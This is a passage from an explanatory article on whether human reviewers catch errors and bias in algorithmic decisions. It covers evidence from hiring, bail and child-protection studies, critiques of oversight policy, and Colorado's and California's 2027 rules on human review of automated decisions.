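*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a loan officer reviewing software's decisions corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong 20 percent of the time, her review lowers the error rate to 14 percent. If the lender switches to software that is wrong only 2 percent of the time, her review raises the error rate to 5.9 percent. Her skill has not changed, but she now reviews 49 correct decisions for every error.

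The average is a poor guide to any particular firm because the results varied greatly, the researchers could explain only part of the variation, and many participants were students or crowdworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of that kind, and their small average gain could have been due to chance.

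### When people override the wrong outputs

A reviewer who left small errors alone could still be useful if she caught the large ones. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether reviewers do this in the autumn of 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, and summarised the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the researchers told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

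When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66 percent chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. But their adjustments reduced accuracy overall, though the loss for the algorithm's estimates was too small to rule out chance. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and made smaller changes when they did.

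If a person's profile suggests a high score but the person did badly, the profile gives a student no reason to doubt a high estimate. A loan officer who sees only a credit score and a few facts about the applicant is in much the same position, but one who can read bank statements has a better chance of noticing a large mistake.

Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating alongside interviews and CVs and could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer, which mattered because the firms trained new employees for weeks and often lost them within about three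 months.

The researchers then examined 91,000 hires that 445 managers made after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6 to 7 percent shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

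This was not an experiment, because nobody assigned managers at random to have more or less discretion. The data also contain no job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks like one who ignored the test. To partly address this problem, the researchers looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over at first and hired in a later month. These people stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, although the similar comparison with yellow applicants was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. In the six firms with output data, the researchers found no sign that exceptions led to more productive hires.

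Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to more skilled jobs. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover that their instincts were wrong.

Reviewers can differ greatly in skill, and a lender may need to identify the good ones. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 percent of American bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A rule that lets every judge override the algorithm gives that 90 percent the same power as the few who can use it well.

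A lender can partly measure how well its own staff catch machine errors, because it learns whether borrowers repay after an officer reverses a refusal. If an officer reverses 200 refusals and 10 of those borrowers default, the default rate is 5 percent, below the 7.7 percent at which Jana's bank would start to lose money. Borrowers approved by another officer might default 15 percent of the time. The bank could then send appeals to the first officer and retrain the second.

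### Biased recommendations

Lawmakers also expect human reviewers to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether they do in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

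The researchers first asked 528 members of the public, who served as the "applicants", to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had solved more sums or returned more money. One group of professionals decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

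The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often. Those who decided without an AI slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

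Participants often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. The result is still worrying for a large employer. If biased advice changes only 5 choices in 100, it changes 500 in 10,000, and the pattern may go unnoticed even when a person reviews every decision.

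EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it paid participants for picking strong performers but not for being fair. The generic AI was also more accurate than the other AI, at about 92 percent versus 85 percent, so participants had a financial reason to use it. But real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

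In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants for "selective adherence", which means following an algorithm mainly when its advice matches a stereotype. They found no such pattern. They suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in the Netherlands over a discriminatory algorithm that authorities used to investigate childcare benefits. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

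### Child-protection staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one.

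Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases up to December 2017 and compared them with what staff had done. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one and about 30 percent of the rest. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

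Staff were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Except at the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. The study therefore offers limited reassurance to a loan applicant or an Uber driver, because the error that hurts them is usually a false alarm. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, and staff seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was malfunctioning.

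Two later studies of the same tool made different comparisons, which makes their findings look contradictory. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that staff reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. One worker, for example, disregarded a parent's ten-year-old prison sentence because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children. These findings can both be true if decisions by staff using the tool were more equal than decisions by staff or the tool alone would have been.

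Randomised trials elsewhere also found that risk scores helped child-protection staff. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 cases in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent when staff could see an algorithm's assessment. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score directed more help to the children at highest risk, and fewer of the children were reported again. Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, so they did not measure whether human judgment improves on the score alone. Their results are consistent with the meta-analysis, in which people with AI did much better than people alone.

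### What the successful reviewers had

The Allegheny staff had information that the tool lacked. They heard the caller describe the child's situation, and they could look up the family's records directly, including the entries that the tool had wrongly read as zero. Similarly, an officer at Jana's bank could catch the namesake's phone bill if he had her letter from the phone company. The ETH students had no comparable second source. The hiring managers had their interviews, but these seem to have misled them, perhaps because a pleasant conversation is a poor guide to how long someone will stay in a call-centre job.

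Managers' knowledge can be more valuable when they know the people involved. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), Peru's environmental enforcement agency gave some analysts lists of cases chosen by managers and gave others lists chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points.

The hotline staff also had time to look at the records, and they had learned to decide cases before the tool existed. Staff hired later will not have that second advantage. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced child-welfare staff stayed closer to the score than senior colleagues who had worked without one. A bank that has automated its lending for ten years may have nobody left who has assessed an application unaided. It could have new officers decide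 practice files without a score for their first few months, though it would be paying to teach skills that they rarely use.

Feedback is the cheapest of these conditions to provide. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A firm could tell its reviewers the outcomes of the cases in which they overrode the AI.

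De-Arteaga and colleagues could say only that access to records, time and earlier training had probably helped reviewers catch errors, because the county never varied these factors one at a time. A company with many reviewers could test a single factor by giving half of them the original documents, or twice as long per file, and counting the known errors each group found.

### Reviewing a stronger system

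Most of this evidence concerns older technology. The hiring test was a questionnaire in use by 2015, the Allegheny data end in 2017, and the European experiment used a simple model trained on 528 people. If newer software makes fewer errors, the inequality above implies that a reviewer with no extra information has to be much more careful about overriding it. But a reviewer who knows something the software cannot know may be as useful as before.

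*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in 2025 in which twelve people checked student tests marked by o4-mini, an OpenAI model released that year. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants found, so they can't show whether the preferred methods worked better.

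Long use of a helpful system may also weaken its reviewers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a social psychologist reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own reasoning. When it later gave wrong advice, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. If it is large, a one-day test of new reviewers would overestimate how well they will catch errors a year later.

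AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, are harder to check because the final result may hide a mistake made along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person reviewing only the outputs cannot reliably catch such errors, and that oversight must happen while the agent works. A survey cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 74 percent of 86 agent systems in use relied primarily on human evaluation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

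### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that poor oversight can do more harm than none. He writes that people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them. The policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials who doubt a system can reassure themselves that someone will check it. When the system causes harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

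Green would still let governments use algorithms, but he proposes replacing blanket requirements for human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Green's argument carries over to business fairly well. Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on every denial, but under his proposal it would have had to show beforehand that its doctors caught wrongful denials. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use environmental slogans. They advise anyone who hears the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of that effect.

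One reply is that Green asks too much of people by focusing on whether they improve decisions. *Better Together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A driver may reasonably want a person to hear his side before he loses his job, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Someone also has to be able to shut down a faulty credit model, and that person can notice that refusals have tripled overnight without being better than the model at predicting defaults. The experiments in the meta-analysis did not measure any of these benefits of oversight.

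This reply works well for shutdown but less well for dignity and the right to contest a decision. Those purposes still require some of the ability that Green doubts people have, because a driver gains little from a hearing with someone who cannot recognise a mistake or is afraid to reverse it.

The Allegheny study is a better answer, since it shows that trained staff with access to the records resisted many wrong scores. Green's general claim about human ability is therefore too strong. His proposal is still reasonable, because a firm whose reviewers are as good as Allegheny's should be able to prove it. But a test before deployment uses practice cases and fresh reviewers, who may perform quite differently after six months of real files. A regulator could deal with this by allowing a limited launch and letting the firm expand only once it has shown that its reviewers catch errors in ordinary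 work.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a position close to Green's. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic. The table compares these assumptions with the evidence, including a few of the report's examples.

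| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was built for | The Allegheny tool kept producing scores after its database queries failed |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The Allegheny tool withheld scores when it had too little information, but also displayed wrong ones |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | A biased AI turned professionals' preference for women into one for men |
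| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95 percent of cases |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Allegheny staff could reject a mandatory flag only with a supervisor's approval, but often did |
| People and machines work better together | They did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two |
| Reviewers have a practical way to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres had one, but heavy workloads and some managers discouraged its use |
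| Explanations improve oversight | They made no significant difference on average |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | It partly did in Allegheny, but not with the biased AI |
| Reviewers know what to do | European professionals asked for guidance on when to override |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They were with pictures of birds, but not with fake hotel reviews |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | European professionals put their employers' interests first |

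The evidence supports most of the list, but several assumptions hold only in some workplaces. Many of the report's examples are famous failures, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They show how oversight can go wrong but not how often, since a reviewer who corrects an error rarely makes the news.

Two of its examples are more informative because they are experiments with specialists. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A credit agency's clear summary of a score could mislead a loan officer in the same way, even though it helps the applicant. The Allegheny tool gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga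 and colleagues think this may have encouraged staff to look at the records themselves.

EDPS also recommends ways to improve oversight. A reviewer can record her own judgment before she sees the machine's, which makes automation bias easier to detect. But she then has to assess every file from the beginning, which takes up most of the time that automation saves. This method therefore suits a small number of important cases. A firm can also have two people review the same decision independently, at about twice the cost, or show reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which earlier research found can reduce automation bias.

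Airport security tests its screeners more cheaply, using software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners at once whether they noticed. This keeps them alert and gives them the feedback that the European professionals lacked. A lender could test its loan officers the same way. If it added 40 test files a day to the 2,000 applications it reviews, they would take two hours of staff time a day at three minutes each, and produce 200 results in a five-day week.

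Like Green, the EDPS wants institutions to evaluate and approve systems before using them, and it argues that a reviewer cannot fix a system that should not exist. Its example is software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions. If the software can't tell nervousness from dishonesty, a recruiter can't usefully correct its scores, and the employer would do better not to buy it.

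## Colorado and California: human review of automated decisions from January 2027

Colorado and California will start to regulate automated decisions on 1 January 2027. In Colorado, a company that rejects someone with the help of software will have to explain the decision and, where commercially reasonable, let a person reconsider it. The company can avoid these duties by showing that the software hardly influenced the result, so it may need evidence of what its employees did. Ben Green proposed a stronger version of this for government agencies. California's rules cover far fewer systems, because they apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

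### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024. It would have required employers who used AI in employment decisions to assess the technology's impact, run risk-management programmes and guard against discrimination by 30 June 2026, according to *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, a law firm's analysis. Legislators replaced those duties before they took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the replacement bill reached the Senate on 1 May 2026, passed by 34 votes to 1 there and 57 to 6 in the House, and had the governor's signature by 14 May.

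The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, leaves out impact assessments and gives rights to individuals instead. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The company using the software must provide:

- a notice beforehand that it uses the software, which can be a prominent link near the application form;
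- within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain-language explanation of the decision and of the software's part in it;
- on request, instructions for obtaining the personal data behind the decision and correcting factual errors in it;
- also on request, "meaningful human review" of the decision and a chance to have it changed, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or a higher price or deposit that is likely to limit someone's access to the service.

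The statute also requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and training to do the review. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and understand the software's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. They may not "default to the system output". These requirements are more specific than those in most laws on human oversight, but they don't mention review time. A regulator could still argue that a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, hasn't considered the evidence.

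Many of the people in the earlier cases would get no help from this law. It covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, so it leaves out self-employed Uber drivers. It also excludes fraud prevention and exempts companies covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, except when they make employment decisions. But Jana, the translator whom a German bank refused because of a namesake's phone bill, would have the right to a correction and a review if she had applied in Colorado.

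### A score that somebody saw

Software "materially influences" a decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial (*de minimis*) factor. The statute left the details to Colorado's attorney general, who adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains how the rules apply to hiring. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence about the person who decided.

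The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had proposed two versions of this test in August. An output was trivial under the stricter version only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while under the looser one it could be trivial if other information had played a significantly larger role. Both versions contained the presumption but listed different evidence for rebutting it.

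| Evidence about the decision-maker | Stricter August version | Looser August version | Adopted in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently analysed substantial other information | Only in general terms | Listed | Listed |
| Had the time reasonably necessary to do so | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Had authority to decide on that basis | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Understood the subject | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
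| Made a decision that was inconsistent with the output | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

The adopted rule combines the evidence from both versions and adds review time. This is an improvement, because an employer can hardly claim that a recruiter who cleared 200 ranked applications in a morning analysed each one. The August presumption also referred to an output that "the decision-maker" had reviewed, while the adopted one refers to "the Deployer", which is the whole company. An employer may therefore find it harder to avoid the presumption by arguing that only a colleague of the decision-maker saw the score.

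In an example from the rules that Staney describes, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list. "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal," according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes.

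Overrides of the software are weaker evidence of real review than they seem. In the study of 15 firms that used a hiring test, managers who made more overrides hired people who left sooner. An employer could also produce a respectable override rate by ignoring the score when candidates were nearly equal. A short note of what the manager read and why it mattered would be better evidence, and would take a minute or two per candidate. Another good method, which the stricter August version would have accepted, is for the manager to record a judgment before seeing the score.

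The presumption determines only whether the law covers a system, not whether anybody discriminated. But an employer that rebuts it owes the applicant no explanation or second review under this law. One of the Uber drivers in Amsterdam lost his right to information in the same way, because the company had interviewed him. Even a manager who has read everything carefully may choose between two good candidates because one scored 91 and the other 84, and the rejected candidate may never learn that the score decided it.

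### One rejected applicant

Elena, a hypothetical applicant in Pueblo, applies to be a dispatcher at a freight company. The company's software ranks the 240 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. Elena has eight years' experience, but the software misreads a date on her CV and records eight months, so it ranks her 112th. No one has opened her application when the company rejects her on 11 January 2027.

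The company can't plausibly say that a person analysed other information about Elena, so the law covers its ranking software. The company has until 10 February to send her an explanation. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have treated a statement that she had not met "internal standards" as too vague. The company would have had to give the principal reasons and, if one of them was a score, disclose the score and the data behind it. Under the draft, a company would also have failed to comply if it couldn't explain how its software influenced the decision. That would make it risky to buy a ranking tool whose maker keeps the reasons secret.

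Suppose the explanation arrives on the last day and gives "eight months' relevant experience" as the main reason. Elena sees the mistake at once. She can also ask for the software's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The adopted rules give the company 15 days to answer, while the August draft gave it ten business days for requests by post or email.

On 12 February she asks for a correction and a human review. She has a right to correct the eight months, because it is a factual error, but not the score, because the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores. This exclusion matters less than it seems to, because the August draft would have entitled her to a new decision based on the corrected data, which software can make in seconds. With eight years' experience she might be ranked ninth.

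The company has 10 days to confirm her request for human review and 45 days to finish the review. If it uses all the time available, she gets her answer on 29 March, 77 days after the rejection. By then another dispatcher has probably been at work for weeks. Under the August draft, companies were to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but an employer can't easily keep a job open for eleven weeks in case one of 239 people complains.

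The review is more useful if the company hires dispatchers regularly, because it can interview Elena for the next vacancy. The company may also find that the software misread other applicants' dates. Still, 45 days is a long time for a reviewer to compare a CV with a database entry. California gives health insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request made before or during treatment, and a medical file is usually harder to read than a CV.

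Under the draft, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision, or that person's subordinate, "whenever feasible". Senior managers would be barred from steering the review, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company would also have to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written reason for the result. The attorney general could use these records to check whether one employee had finished 60 reviews in an hour. Similar records could have settled much of the argument about Cigna's doctors.

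### No software in the second review

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the human review. A reviewer who uses a second model to check the first may end up with two scores to follow instead of one. The ban also stops a company from automating the review itself, which would be tempting when requests pile up.

It has a drawback, though, because in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people helped by an AI did considerably better on average than people alone. Software could put Elena's CV beside the data that the company extracted from it and highlight the difference, which a tired reviewer might miss.

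The ban may not cover every automated tool. The August draft applied it to "ADMT", the statute's term for automated decision-making technology, and the statute excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review of administrative processing. If the adopted rule uses the term the same way, a reviewer could probably have a Spanish reference letter translated but could not ask for a new ranking. That is a sensible limit, but a summary can leave out a sentence that would have changed the result, so the reviewer should also read the original documents.

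### What is commercially reasonable

The statute gives a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and doesn't define the phrase. The August draft listed seven factors for companies and regulators to weigh together:

- the type of review required;
- how much harm the adverse outcome causes;
- whether it is reversible;
- the value of looking at the available primary evidence;
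- the company's size and capacity;
- the additional cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- whether qualified reviewers are available.

A company that refused a review would have had to prove with specific evidence that it was unreasonable.

Several of these factors fit into a simple comparison. Let *q* be the chance that a review changes the outcome, *h* the harm it would then undo, and *c* the cost of the review. The review does more good than it costs if

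*q* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose a review of a job application takes 45 minutes at $40 an hour, so *c* is $30. If the job would be worth an extra $5,000 to the applicant in the first year and one review in 20 succeeds, the expected benefit is $250, well above the cost. For a store credit card that would save a customer $20 a year, the same chance of success gives an expected first-year benefit of $1, well below $30.

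One of the draft's examples required little of the reviewer. A customer applies for a shop card at the till, the software refuses her, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That keeps the cost low, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that a reviewer consider relevant primary evidence. If her score included a namesake's debt, the review would miss the error, because the software would have worked as intended. Under the draft, she would get a fuller review only if her request indicated that the software had lacked important information or had been unsuitable for her case, so customers who know what to write would be more likely to get one.

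Company size is harder to weigh. A rejected applicant loses as much at a firm with 12 employees as at one with 12,000, but the small firm may have a single recruiter and nobody independent to review her work. It is reasonable to excuse such a firm from a full review, but it should still have to read a corrected CV, since that takes ten minutes.

The draft also presumed that a review was reasonable when the harm was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". In its example, a landlord used software to decide against renewing a tenant's lease, and the software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. The landlord would have had to review this evidence unless it could show that a review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. This would protect a tenant about to lose her home much more strongly than a list of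 seven factors, because the landlord would still have to carry out an expensive review if it could afford one.

It is unclear whether the adopted rules kept that presumption. According to the headline of a legal analysis that Staney cites, they give human review "a commercial reasonableness roadmap", which suggests that they kept some guidance on what is commercially reasonable. But Staney's own account, which concentrates on hiring, doesn't mention a presumption for basic needs. Tenants and landlords should therefore not rely on the August wording. Even if the presumption survived, Elena might not benefit from it, because the draft gave housing as an example of a basic need but didn't specify whether a job was one.

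### California's narrower rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states. A company comes under California's rules only if its software substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the company uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

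- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules therefore cover a company whose staff only click "confirm", but not one that gives its staff the knowledge, information and power to disagree. That gives companies a reason to improve the original decision instead of adding a complaints procedure afterwards. Colorado's adopted rules create a similar incentive, since much the same facts help to rebut the presumption. The main difference is that Colorado starts by presuming that a score mattered once the employer has reviewed it, whereas in California a score can matter a lot without bringing the company under the rules, if a competent person has really examined the case.

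The California test is awkward to apply to a shortlist. If Elena had applied there, the recruiter would have known how to read the ranking and had the power to change it, but would have looked at only 20 applications. The company would have rejected the other 220 without human involvement, so the rules should cover those decisions. The company could avoid the rules by having the recruiter spend five minutes on each of the 220, which would take about 18 hours and, at $35 an hour, cost roughly $640 per vacancy. An employer with 200 such vacancies a year would pay about $128,000. Reviewing only on request could cost far less. If 3 percent of the 44,000 rejected applicants asked for a 45-minute review, the work would take 990 hours and cost about $35,000, but the employer would miss every error affecting applicants who did not ask.

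Even when the rules apply, Elena might not get a human appeal in California. Companies generally have to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. But a company doesn't have to offer either for a tool it uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Elena would still be entitled to a notice and to information about how the software had used her data. She would have neither right if the rules didn't cover the employer. They cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such thresholds and includes nonprofits.

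California's privacy regulator originally drafted rules closer to Colorado's law, which also covered software that substantially *facilitated* a human decision. It narrowed them in 2025 after objections from businesses, legislators and the governor. Its staff estimated that the change would cut companies' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered, so most of the savings would come from covering fewer businesses. The estimates include only companies' costs, not what a rejected applicant loses when nobody has to explain the decision to her.

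California has since added SB 947, signed in September 2026, which covers employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025 that would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software for such decisions. He objected to how widely its notice requirements applied. Requiring human involvement makes sense for discipline and dismissal because employers make far fewer of these decisions than they receive job applications, and the worker's own account often provides evidence that the software lacks, as it did for Uber's drivers.

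### Too many decisions and too little time

Business groups wanted Colorado to move closer to California. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) argued in July that Colorado's threshold, which counts any output that is more than a trivial factor, is much lower than California's. It feared the broad wording would disrupt routine commercial and employment operations and leave companies with different rules in each state. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) preferred the looser August version, because under the stricter one almost every model output in a credit decision would count as material, even where independent factors "actually drove the decision".

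They are right about the reach of the rule. Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the August presumption fitted most screening tools in applicant tracking systems, as well as software that ranks CVs. A lender may run an application through several models, and if each affects the final decision even slightly, the lender has to explain them all. But much of the extra work is in notices and explanations, which software can produce. Human review, the costly part, is needed only when someone with an adverse outcome asks for it, and even then the company can argue that it isn't commercially reasonable.

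The US Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the timetable. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or for staged dates. Crenshaw suggested that human review could be among the first duties to start, since it has the greatest effect. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replied that this promise doesn't bind the office and that the office had not defined the phrase. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups at the 26 October public hearing also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws.

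The complaint about time is the strongest of these. The attorney general adopted the rules only 43 days before they apply, and in that time a company must find and train reviewers, rewrite its notices and get explanations from its software suppliers. Companies have known the statute's main duties since May, which weakens the argument for a full year. Three or six months would have been a fair compromise for the details that changed in November.

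Crenshaw also criticised the office for publishing no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. This too is fair, since California's figures at least allowed people to argue about whether the savings were worth it. Colorado did let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposed rules' publication in the state register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

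By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. A broad threshold makes it harder for a company to avoid giving explanations by adding a person to the process, a tactic Levitina warned about in Europe.

Explanations cost little per case, so a better compromise would require one whenever a score played any real part in a decision, and require human review only when nobody had properly examined the case before. Colorado's law comes fairly close to this, except that an employer with good evidence of human judgment avoids both requirements.

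### A law that may start without enforcement

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the statute, so Elena can't sue the freight company under it if her review never happens. She keeps any claim under existing discrimination law. If a violation can be cured, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to cure it before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The cure period makes sense for a missing notice, which the company can post, but it is less clear what a cure would be when a job has gone to someone else.

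The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the law would require another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week. The law applies for only half of that year and the office has other staff, but two extra days a week is still very little for supervising employers, banks, landlords and colleges across a state. The office will probably depend on complaints. From January 2028, it must report annually on the actions it brings and the cure periods it offers. The statute doesn't require it to publish how many people ask for reviews or how many decisions change as a result, which would be the best evidence of whether the right works.

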